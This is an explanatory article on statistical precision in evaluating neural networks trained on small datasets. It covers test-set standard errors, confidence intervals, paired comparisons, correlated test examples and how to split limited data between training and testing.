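# How test-set and training-set size affect judgements of generalisation in small-data deep learning

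## Training sets, test sets and what a test score estimates

Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on examples that were not used in its training. Researchers judge it by a test score, which they get by training a neural network on one set of labelled examples and counting its correct answers on another. With only dozens, hundreds or low thousands of labelled examples, that score depends heavily on how many are used for testing, and on how many, and which, are used for training.

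Suppose that a network trained on 100 images, showing ten kinds of object, names the object correctly in 18 of 20 test images, a score of 90%. The same network then classifies 10,000 further images from the same source and gets 7,800 right, or 78%. A network whose long-run accuracy is 78% will get 18 or more right in a random batch of 20 about 15% of the time, so chance can easily explain the higher score. The 20 images show little more than that the network does far better than guessing, while the 10,000 place its accuracy on images from this source within about one percentage point of 78%. Neither test shows how well the same training procedure would do with a different 100 training images, or whether a rival procedure would beat it.

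### The three sets and the two errors

The training set consists of the labelled examples that an algorithm uses to fit the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Most methods also have settings that fitting does not determine, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or when to stop training. Researchers choose these by comparing candidates on a validation set, which contains separate labelled examples. They use the test set only to measure performance, not to fit weights or choose settings.

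The validation set is therefore part of the data that the method uses. If someone tries thirty stopping times and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is partly due to chance and will tend to overestimate the network's performance on new data. The same happens to a test score once somebody uses it to make a choice. Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example by looking at the most similar training examples. Choosing the number of neighbours by test performance looks like a minor problem, but a real project contains many such choices. Leakage is the general term for information about test examples reaching the training process. In practice, people often don't clearly separate validation and test sets. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a standard textbook,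 that the accuracies they report are really validation accuracies, because their experiments have no true test sets.

The true error of a fixed network *f* is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the source:

e(*f*) = P( *f*(X) ≠ Y )

Here X is an example and Y is its correct label. The true error is the error rate the network would show on unlimited new examples, and nobody can observe it directly. The test error, which is the error rate on a finite test set (10% and 22% in the opening case), is an estimate of the true error. Test-set noise is the chance difference between the test error and the true error.

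The network is fixed before the test examples are drawn, so Zhang, Lipton and colleagues treat test error as an ordinary estimate of an average from a sample. Over many random test sets, the overestimates and underestimates balance out. A single estimate is typically off by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test examples. Loog notes that a test set of one example can only give an error of 0 or 100%.

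### Why training error cannot do the job

Training error, the fraction of the training set that the network gets wrong, is usually lower than the error on new examples because the network's weights depend on the training examples. Loog describes its use as a major mistake that practitioners still make, and it is tempting when labels are scarce because it requires no extra ones. If the network in the opening case labels all 100 of its training images correctly, the estimated gap between training error and test error is 22 percentage points with the large test set and 10 with the small one. An estimate of the gap includes all the noise from the test set.

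A low training error is weak evidence that a network will generalise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed this using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The researchers replaced the training labels with random ones and trained ordinary image networks without changing the training settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but they would be wrong about nine times in ten on new images with equally random labels, because there was no relationship between image and label to learn. The same sort of network trained on the original labels also reaches a training error close to zero, but its test error is low.

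In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and true error when the available functions have limited capacity, meaning limited flexibility to fit arbitrary labels. The guarantee does not cover a network that can fit random labels. They also consider noisy data, where some labels are unpredictable and even the best possible classifier has a true error of *q*. A network that fits every training example has a training error of zero and a true error of at least *q*, so the gap is at least *q* however large the training set grows.

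Zhang, Lipton and colleagues stress that when a model is flexible enough to memorise its training data, a low training error implies neither a low true error nor a high one, so memorisation is not in itself a sign of failure. They also remark that the classical guarantees, applied to deep networks, might require trillions of training examples where thousands suffice in practice. Researchers therefore establish generalisation after training, by testing the model on held-out examples, and their conclusions depend on how well that test measures the true error.

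### Three questions about one score

People use test scores to judge how good a trained network is, how good a training method is at a given training-set size, and which of two methods is better. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference between the first two uses with two imaginary products. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into the machine, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells a mail program that learns to recognise each user's junk mail ships the learning algorithm itself, so it needs to know how well the algorithm will work with training sets that do not exist yet.

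For the blood-cell instrument, the main source of chance variation is which examples are drawn for the test set. The classifier is fixed, so the company can estimate its true error as precisely as its budget allows by enlarging the test set, unless some labels are wrong. Dietterich observes that if a given fraction of the test labels is randomly wrong, no classifier can be expected to score an error below that fraction, and adding more labels of the same quality does not lower this limit.

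The junk-mail company needs an average over possible training sets. Write *f*ₛ for the network that a method produces from a training set S of *n* examples, and ē(*n*) for the average of e(*f*ₛ) over all training sets of that size and all random seeds (the seed fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training). The distance between one observed test error and this average then has two parts:

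test error − ē(*n*) = [ test error − e(*f*ₛ) ] + [ e(*f*ₛ) − ē(*n*) ]

The first bracket is test-set noise. The second is training variation, the differences in true error between networks that the same method produces from different samples or seeds. Increasing the test set from 20 images to 10,000 nearly eliminates test-set noise but does not change training variation. The 78% in the opening case is therefore a precise estimate of one network's accuracy, but it is only one example of the accuracies the method could produce. A different set of 100 training images might have produced a network with a true accuracy of 74% or 81%.

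That spread can be measured only by training repeatedly. Dietterich describes a design from DELVE, a project on evaluating learning methods, for people who have plenty of labelled data but want to study small training sets. The design splits the data into one test set and several non-overlapping training sets of size *n*, trains the method on each training set, and averages the scores on the common test set. A method's learning curve is its expected true error, ē(*n*), as a function of *n*.

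The error of one network and the average error of a method are easy to confuse because the same procedure can seem to estimate both. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and tests it on that part. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise and given input values, the resulting estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the final model, which is trained on all the data. The estimate comes closer to the average error over training sets of that size. Their proof does not extend to neural networks, but the distinction between the two errors still applies, as does their point that someone deploying a particular model wants that model's error, while a researcher comparing algorithms may want the average.

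When two methods are compared, chance affects both scores. If the two networks classify the same test examples, an unusually hard batch lowers both scores, so some of the test-set noise cancels in the difference. Training variation may not cancel. Suppose that two methods each produce one network from the same 100 images, and that the networks score 78% and 80% on the same 10,000 test images. This is good evidence that the second network is better than the first, but weak evidence that the second method is better, since a new training set or seed might reverse the order. Dietterich therefore counts two methods as equal when their error rates agree on average over random training sets of a fixed size. His scheme applies to all kinds of learning algorithms, and his example of randomness inside the algorithm is the random starting weights of neural networks.

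The fixed training-set size also matters when comparing methods. Loog points out that simple classifiers often improve quickly with more data and level off early, while complex ones start worse and end better. A simple classifier may therefore be the better choice at 100 examples and the worse one at 10,000.

### Independent examples from one source

Everything so far assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source, that is, that they are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for reading a test error as an estimate of true error: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be an i.i.d. sample from the population of interest, and there must be enough of them. A larger test set helps only with the last condition.

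Related test examples are not independent. Ten photographs of the same dog carry less information than photographs of ten dogs, so a score on 1,000 images with several of each dog may be only as precise as a score on far fewer independent images. The effective test size is the number of independent examples that would give the same precision.

It does more damage when the test data come from a different source than the data the model will be used on, because a larger test set does not correct the mismatch. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues describe a self-driving car company that trained a roadside detector using images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had rendered every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. Testing on a million more rendered images would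 have measured the error on rendered roads more precisely without showing how the detector would perform on real ones.

Another of their cases shows how a shortage of data can create the mismatch. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate these groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. A test set of any size drawn from the same samples would have had the same flaw, and the classifier would have scored excellent accuracy on it.

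In the opening case, the 20 images and the 10,000 came from the same source by assumption. If the 20 had come from the same camera as the training images and the 10,000 from the web, the difference in source could also have explained the drop from 90% to 78%, and it would have been impossible to tell from the two scores alone which explanation was right.

### What counts as small data

"Small data" has no agreed threshold. In tabular data, it usually means hundreds of rows. In image recognition, it can mean a few labelled images per class, and in puzzle solving, about a thousand puzzles. Much of the research on why networks generalise has used far larger datasets. In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) counted the papers at two leading conferences in 2017 that mentioned neural networks in the title or abstract. More than half used one of four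 image datasets, each with at least 60,000 images.

At the time, many researchers expected large networks to overfit badly on a few hundred examples, matching the training set closely but doing poorly on new data. Olson and colleagues tested this on 116 data sets from the UCI repository, a public archive of mostly tabular data. The median data set had 601 training cases, a quarter had about 200 or fewer, and the smallest had 10. They trained the same network on each data set, without tuning it to the data. The network had ten hidden layers of 100 units each, and averaged 155 weights per training example. They compared it with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and had performed best in an earlier study of the same collection.

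Random forests were more accurate than the networks on 72 of the 116 data sets, with an average lead of 2.4 percentage points. The lead fell to 1.5 points when the networks used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Results on some data sets were far from the average. On one artificial problem, the network reached 90.3% accuracy and the forest 62.9%, less than the 65% that would come from always guessing the more common class. These results are compatible with the view of Zhang, Lipton and colleagues that on many tasks deep learning needs thousands of examples to outperform simpler methods, since the networks came close to random forests, a strong method, but did not beat them on average.

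Once large networks became competitive on small data sets, small differences in accuracy began to matter, but such differences are hard to measure with so little data. If every row of a 601-row table is tested once, an accuracy of 80% has a typical chance error of about 1.6 points, and with 208 rows about 2.8. The forests' average lead was similar in size, but it could be distinguished from chance because it was averaged over 116 data sets. Olson and colleagues also simulated a problem in which a formula supplied as many labelled examples as they wanted. They trained on 400 points and tested on 10,000, and the network scored 85% and the forest 84%.

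## How many test examples a conclusion needs

Researchers need more test examples to detect smaller differences in accuracy. Twenty images are enough to show that a ten-class network does better than guessing. Showing that it is two percentage points more accurate than another network can take about 2,000 images, even when both are tested on the same ones.

### The standard error of a test score

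Take a fixed network with a true accuracy of *p*, and give it one point for each right answer and none for each wrong one. The points for a single example have a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the *n* test examples are independent, their variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total number of points by *n* turns it into an accuracy and divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is the square root of that:

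standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

37steps, a website on pattern recognition, gives the same derivation for the error rate. The result is identical because swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves the formula unchanged.

With enough test examples, the scores from repeated tests follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, *p*. This distance is the 95% margin. Researchers don't know *p*, so they use the observed accuracy to estimate the standard error.

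| Test examples | Standard error at 80% accuracy | 95% margin at 80% | 95% margin at 50% | 95% margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 11.1 points | 13.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test examples. The margin is widest at an accuracy of 50%, so someone who can't predict how well a network will do can plan for that case. Zhang and colleagues calculate in their textbook that, in this case, about 2,500 examples reduce the standard error to one percentage point and about 10,000 reduce the 95% margin to one point. They add that many popular test sets contain 10,000 examples, and that thousands of papers a year nonetheless present improvements of a point or less as successes.

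In the formula, the margin depends only on *p* and the number of test examples, so the size of the training set affects it only through *p*. A network trained on 50 examples and one trained on five million have the same margin if both are right 80% of the time and both are tested on 100 examples. A small training set therefore does not justify a small test set, although deciding how to divide a limited supply of labels between the two is a harder problem. The margin also applies to a single trained network and does not include the variation between training runs.

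For a 2003 competition, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues chose datasets with enough examples to leave a test set that could give statistically significant results (*Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*). One dataset had 100 training examples and 700 test examples, and another had 300 and 2,000.

### A guarantee for any number of examples

The normal approximation becomes exact only as the test set grows without limit. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of bounded quantities, holds at any size. If ê is the test error, *e* the true error and *t* the tolerated difference between them, then

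P( |ê − *e*| ≥ *t* ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and *t* to one percentage point gives

*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

Zhang and colleagues get about 15,000 because they use the one-sided form, which lacks the factor of 2 and limits the risk of an error in only one direction. R-bloggers' *What is a Good Test Set Size?* (2021) applies the two-sided form to penalties other than a simple count of mistakes, where the required number of examples grows with the square of the penalty's range. Estimating a penalty with a range of 14 units to within 0.1 takes 36,152 test examples, whatever the size of the training set.

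Hoeffding's inequality requires more examples than the normal approximation for two reasons. First, it doesn't use the true accuracy, so it has to cover the worst case. At an accuracy of 80%, the normal approximation requires only about 6,100 examples for a margin of one point. Second, it gives a simple upper bound on the probability of a large error, and this bound is well above the probability itself. With 9,604 test examples and a true accuracy of 50%, the probability of being off by more than a point is about 5%, but Hoeffding's upper bound is 29%.

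Both calculations concern one network, chosen before anyone looked at the test set. If a researcher wants 95% confidence that all 20 networks in a study score within one point of their true accuracies, dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises Hoeffding's figure from 18,400 to about 33,400. The increase is modest because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of networks. But this holds only if the researcher fixed all 20 in advance. If the score of one network influenced the design of the next, the later networks are no longer independent of the test set, a problem Zhang and colleagues call adaptive overfitting.

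### Low error rates

A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for a network that makes mistakes on only 1% of examples, since it is as large as the error rate itself. Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, worked out a standard for this situation in handwriting recognition. If the expected error rate is about 1% and the test set has at least 10,000 independent characters, the true error rate is at most 1.25 times the observed one with 95% confidence, and a difference between two recognisers of 0.3 times the observed error rate is significant at the same confidence level.

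The binomial formula agrees with both figures. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 characters means about 100 mistakes, with a standard error of 0.1 points. A one-sided 95% upper limit is then about 1.18%, below the stated 1.25%. If one recogniser makes 100 mistakes and another makes 70, their error rates differ by 0.3 points. This is more than two standard errors, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.13 points even if each recogniser has its own test set.

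When errors are rare, the relative precision of a measured error rate depends almost entirely on the number of mistakes in the test. With 100 mistakes, the standard error is about a tenth of the error rate. Getting 100 mistakes takes 500 test examples at an error rate of 20%, 2,000 at 5% and 10,000 at 1%. On 100 test examples, a network with an error rate of 1% is expected to make one mistake, but a network with an error rate of 3% has about a one-in-five chance of making no more than one.

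### Small tests and extreme scores

The normal approximation is inaccurate when there are few test examples or when the accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. In the opening case, where a network got 18 of 20 images right, it gives a range of 77% to 103% for the true accuracy. 37steps recommends the approximation only if the number of test examples times the error rate is at least 10. This requires at least 50 examples at an accuracy of 80%, 200 at 95% and 1,000 at 99%, so the margins of 6.0 and 4.3 points in the last column of the table are unreliable.

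A confidence interval based on the estimated standard error is even more misleading when a model gets every test example right. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text written by language models, gives the example of 180 correct answers out of 180. The estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the test had shown that the model never fails.

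The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the observed score. It contains every *p* for which the observed accuracy p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. Solving that condition for *p* gives the two ends of the interval, with *z* = 1.96:

[ p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

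The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal distribution. It excludes a true accuracy if a model with that accuracy would score at least as high as the observed score less than 2.5% of the time, or at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
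| 80 of 100 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 70.8% to 87.3% |
| 180 of 180 | 100% to 100% | 97.9% to 100% | 98.0% to 100% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% |

Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, applied exact limits on the true error rate to public datasets. One classifier made no mistakes on 107 test examples of glass, but its true error rate could still be as high as 3.3%. Several made no mistakes on 4,062 test examples of mushrooms, where the limit was 0.09%. None of these classifiers was a neural network, but the same calculation applies to neural networks because it uses only the number of mistakes and the number of test examples.

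*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines how much the choice of interval matters. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation, and the title refers to large language model (LLM) tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Bowyer et al. mention a mathematics competition with 15 problems and plot results from a tool-use test with 20 questions. Training the models on enormous amounts of text does not reduce the uncertainty of a 20-question score.

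Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of tests. The normal intervals contained it in only 92.5% of tests with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals performed well at every test size, as did Bayesian intervals, which are calculated by assuming all accuracies are equally likely beforehand and then updating on the answers. For 18 correct out of 20, the Bayesian interval runs from 69.6% to 97.0%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

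This simulation favours the Bayesian method over the Wilson interval, because the true accuracies came from the same even distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. When the researchers drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that it is hard to know beforehand how many examples are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. Their case is strongest for tests with a few dozen examples and for scores near 0% or 100%. For 80 correct out of 100, the three intervals in the table differ by little more than one percentage point at either end.

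Later work supports the main recommendation but limits part of it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations and also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 examples. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15. However, Arawjo found that a Bayesian method designed for comparing two models on a small test performs worse beyond about 125 examples. The paired method of Bowyer and colleagues may have the same problem, because it draws 10,000 candidate values at random and weights them by how well they fit the answers, and fewer candidates fit as the test gets larger.

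### Comparing two networks on the same examples

Suppose network A gets 80% of 1,000 test images right and network B gets 82%. Both are right on 760 images and both are wrong on 140. Only A is right on 40, and only B is right on 60, so one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the images.

If each network had its own 1,000 images, the variances of the two scores would add up, and the standard error of the gap would be

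√( (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 1,000 ) ≈ 1.75 points

Treating the two networks' results as independent gives a 95% margin of 3.4 points on the two-point gap. The networks classified the same images, so their results can be paired. Each image scores +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, 0.02. The variance is the fraction of images that only one network got right, minus the square of the gap, or 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The standard error falls to √(0.0996/1,000), about 1 point, and the margin to just under 2 points.

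McNemar's test uses the same idea. It leaves out the 900 images on which the networks were both right or both wrong, and compares the 60–40 split among the rest with what a fair coin would produce. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the evidence for B is borderline. With 100 test images and the same percentages, the split would be 6–4, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven three times out of four. Guyon and colleagues used McNemar's test to rank the entries in the 2003 competition and counted one entry as more accurate than another only when the test found a difference at the 5% level.

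A borderline result also means that the experiment could easily have missed the difference. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. If the true gap is two points and the networks disagree on 10% of images, 1,000 images give a power of only about 50%. The number of images for a power of 80% is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0996 / 0.02² ≈ 1,950

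Here 0.84 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 80% power. With separate test sets, each network would need about 6,000 images. The number needed for a paired test depends on how often the networks disagree. If they disagreed on 30% of images instead of 10%, detecting the same two-point gap would take about 5,900. Larger gaps need far fewer images, about 300 for a five-point gap with 10% disagreement.

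Pairing can widen the margin instead of narrowing it. University of Groningen's *Confidence limits for a recognition rate p as a function of Nsamples*, a web page from 1995, describes two handwriting recognisers that are each right half the time, but on opposite halves of the test set. Their total scores are the same, although an ideal combination of the two would be right every time. On 1,000 characters, their paired margin is 6.2 points, wider than the unpaired 4.4, because one recogniser is right exactly when the other is wrong.

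### Related examples and effective test size

All these figures assume independent test examples. With several characters by one writer, or several scans of one patient, the effective test size is smaller than the number of examples. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each source contributes *m* examples, then

effective test size = *n* / ( 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ )

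The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results from one source are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different sources, and 1 if the network always gets all of a source's examples right or all of them wrong.

Suppose a test set contains 200 scans, four from each of 50 patients, and ρ is 0.6. The effective test size is 200/2.8, or about 71. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin is about 9 points, compared with 5.5 for 200 independent scans. Adding new patients would narrow the margin much more than adding scans of the same 50, which could never raise the effective size above 50/0.6, or about 83.

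Even a weak correlation matters when each source contributes many examples. Guyon and colleagues suggested in 1998 that researchers could obtain their 10,000 independent characters by taking 100 from each of 100 writers. If ρ were only 0.01, those characters would be worth about 5,000 independent ones, and if it were 0.05, about 1,700.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on a school mathematics test whose problems are generated by filling in templates with different details. Qiu gave the problems to a small language model and repeatedly drew samples of 100. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample had ten problems from each of ten templates. The estimated ρ was 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to only 13 independent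 ones. The standard deviation grew by a factor of about 3.5, more than the 2.8 the formula predicts. Qiu attributes the difference to the samples with 100 different templates, which varied less because they included a large share of all the templates available. Correcting for the limited number of templates almost entirely closed the gap.

Other sources of similarity do less harm. In a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation (ρ) of about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The correlation depends on both the model and the test, so a value from one study may not apply to another.

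Ordinary intervals do not reveal the problem. With ten templates, 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised this to 85%. For the programming tasks, resampling whole projects failed completely when all 40 tasks came from one project, because a single project cannot show how much projects differ. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results or a pilot study with more sources. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at small sizes.

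*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason in games, used repeated trials that shared a prompt, a history and a game. Confidence intervals that accounted for these shared features were typically 4.1 times as wide as the same model's Wilson intervals, which treat trials as independent. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the effective test size was about one seventeenth of the number of trials.

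### Coarse scores and apparent jumps

A test of *n* examples can only produce scores in steps of 1/*n*. The Groningen page notes that with 20 words, a single mistake lowers the recognition rate by five points. A network with some real ability can also score zero on a small test. If its true accuracy is 5%, it gets nothing right on a 30-item test 21% of the time, and if its true accuracy is 10%, this happens 4% of the time. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective behaviour in language models, therefore gives an interval of 0 to 11.4% for the rate of each behaviour that never occurred in 30 trials.

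This matters for claims that an ability appears suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected that such jumps may come from the choice of measure. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, summarises it, scores on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match jump, while the probabilities behind them improve smoothly.

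A small test can make the leap in accuracy look sharper. Suppose that four models of increasing size get each digit of a five-digit answer right 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and that a sum counts as correct only if all five digits are right. If the digits are independent, the models get 1%, 3%, 8% and 17% of sums right. On a 30-sum test, the smallest model scores zero 73% of the time and the next one 39% of the time, while the largest gets about five right on average. The scores could easily be 0, 0, 2 and 5, which would make it look as if the two smaller models could not add. On 10,000 sums, the same models would get about 100, 310, 780 and 1,680 right, showing that even the smallest sometimes adds correctly.

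Coarse scores cannot explain every reported jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that emergence still appears with continuous measures. It rejects the probability of the correct option as a measure for multiple-choice questions, because it does not show how well a model distinguishes the correct option from the wrong ones. The paper concludes, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear when a model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, reaches a tipping point. Most of its tests were large. One had 1,319 mathematics problems, where a score of zero would imply a true accuracy of at most about 0.3%, and another had 14,042 questions. One validation set had only 100 examples, which the researchers considered too few, so they merged it with that benchmark's training examples.

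The same caution applies when the training set grows instead of the model. If a network gets 0 of 30 test items right after 100 training examples and 5 of 30 after 200, its true accuracy may have risen only slightly, even though the change looks like a breakthrough. The Wilson intervals for the two scores overlap, running from 0 to 11% and from 7% to 34%.

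## Dividing scarce data between training and testing

Detecting a two-point difference in accuracy between two networks takes about 2,000 test examples if the networks disagree on a tenth of them, regardless of training-set size. Many projects nevertheless split their data by percentage, often with 80% for training and 20% for testing. With 100,000 labelled examples, a 20% test set contains 20,000, and an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point. With 500 labelled examples, the test set contains 100 and the margin is nearly 8 points. With 100, the test set contains 20 and the margin is more than 17 points.

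Reliably testing a network trained on little data often takes more examples than training it did. If a study is about training on 200 examples and needs 2,000 test examples to answer its question, the test set is ten times as large as the training set. The ratio itself doesn't matter, because the number of test examples needed depends on the question, and the ratio is high only because the training set is small. Researchers who train on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 usually test on the remaining 10,000, which is a fifth of the training set's size but five times the 2,000 in this example. Some small-data studies need only a small test set. If one network is right 95% of the time and another 60%, 50 test examples will almost always show which is better.

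### A collection of 500 examples

Suppose a method's average true error after training on *n* examples is 0.10 + *n*^(−0.5). The first term is a 10% error that more training data cannot reduce. The second adds 10 percentage points at 100 examples and 5 at 400. Someone with 500 labelled examples could split them in several ways, or train on all 500 and test on 10,000 others from the same source.

| Training examples | Test examples | True error | Standard error of the test score | 95% margin |
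|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 15.0% | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 250 | 250 | 16.3% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 20.0% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 10,000 others | 14.5% | 0.35 | 0.7 |

With 500 examples and the usual 80/20 split, the network trains on 400, and its observed error on the other 100 could easily be anything from 8% to 22%. Moving 300 examples from training to testing cuts the standard error by less than half and raises the network's error rate by five percentage points. The test is then fairly precise, but it measures a network trained on only 100 examples, which nobody with 500 would want to use.

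If the owner wants to know the error rate after training on all 500 examples, which is 14.5%, the test score differs from it because the score varies by chance and because the network it measures is worse than the one the owner will use. The combined error (the root of the sum of the two squares) is typically 3.6 points for the 400/100 split, 3.0 for 250/250 and 5.9 for 100/400. The best split is near 290/210, where the typical error is 2.9 points. That is about eight times the error of the test on 10,000 other examples, before counting the differences between one training sample and another.

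### Research and practice

The last row of the table requires 10,000 more labelled examples. Anyone who had them and only wanted a good network would train on them too, which under the same formula would reduce the error from 14.5% to about 11%. A large test set makes sense only when there is a reason not to train on its examples.

Researchers who study small training sets have a reason to keep most of their labelled data for testing. They can draw 500 training examples from a large collection and test on thousands of the others, as Olson, Wyner and Berk did with their simulated data. Training on the extra examples would defeat the purpose, which is to find out what a method can do with 500. Because the labels already exist, a large test set requires little more than computing time.

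In practice, each label may require money or a patient's time, and the developer has no more labelled examples to draw on. According to Loog, the client should get a classifier trained on all the data, because more data usually makes it better, but a fair estimate of its error needs examples it did not learn from. The more examples the developer sets aside for testing, the less the tested classifier resembles the one the client receives.

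*Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound* (Laber and Murphy, 2012) gives an example from mental health, where a classifier might sort patients into high and low risk of relapse. The data come from clinical trials, which are expensive and which many patients do not complete. Laber and Murphy define the small-sample setting as one with too few data to spare any for a test set. They add that setting examples aside can make the classifier noticeably worse.

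A researcher who compares methods at 500 training examples but has 60,000 labelled images has no good reason to test on only 100 of them. A hospital with 500 patients has to draw both its training and test data from that group. It can use published results from large tests to decide which method to try, but those results do not measure how well its own network performs on its own patients.

### Theories of the best split

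Since at least 1962, statisticians have tried to calculate the best way to divide a fixed dataset. Their answers range from holding out a tenth of the data to holding out nearly all of it, mainly because they define "best" differently. The reasons for these differences also apply to neural networks, but the exact percentages do not, because none of the three results below comes from a theory of neural networks.

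In *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, a paper from the mid-1990s, Kearns considers a learner that trains a series of models of increasing complexity on one part of the data and uses the held-out part to pick one. The aim is to make the chosen model as accurate as possible. Kearns calls the held-out part a test set, but it serves as a validation set.

If *m* is the total number of examples, γ the share held out and *d* the number of parameters, the upper bound on the chosen model's error contains two terms that depend on the split. Leaving out constants and a logarithm in the first, they are

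√( *d* / ((1 − γ)*m*) ) and √( log((1 − γ)*m*) / (γ*m*) )

Training on fewer examples adds error, and the added error grows with the complexity of the model. Choosing between models on a finite held-out set also adds error, but this error depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so a modest held-out set is enough to choose among many of them.

Kearns tested this on an artificial problem. He divided a line into equal segments with alternating labels, and the learner had to find where the label changed. Each experiment used 5,000 examples, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. With only 10 segments, holding out anything from 10% to 50% of the examples gave nearly the lowest error. With 100 segments, holding out half was clearly worse. Holding out about 10% was close to the best choice for every number of segments tried, up to 500. The learner was not a neural network,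 but Kearns reports similar curves from experiments that used held-out data to decide how long to train a neural network.

Ten percent of 5,000 examples is 500. With so many wrong labels, an error rate measured on 500 examples has a standard error of about two percentage points, which was precise enough for choosing a good model but would make a poor published estimate. In a collection of 500, the same 10% would be 50 examples, far fewer than in Kearns's experiments.

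Afendras and Markatou (2015), in *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators*, looked for the split that makes the estimated error vary least from one sample to another, rather than trying to make the model accurate. For a broad family of ways to score errors, they found that this split uses half the data for training, whatever the distribution the data come from. They found the same for linear regression with squared error, and in simulations of logistic regression, a simple classifier.

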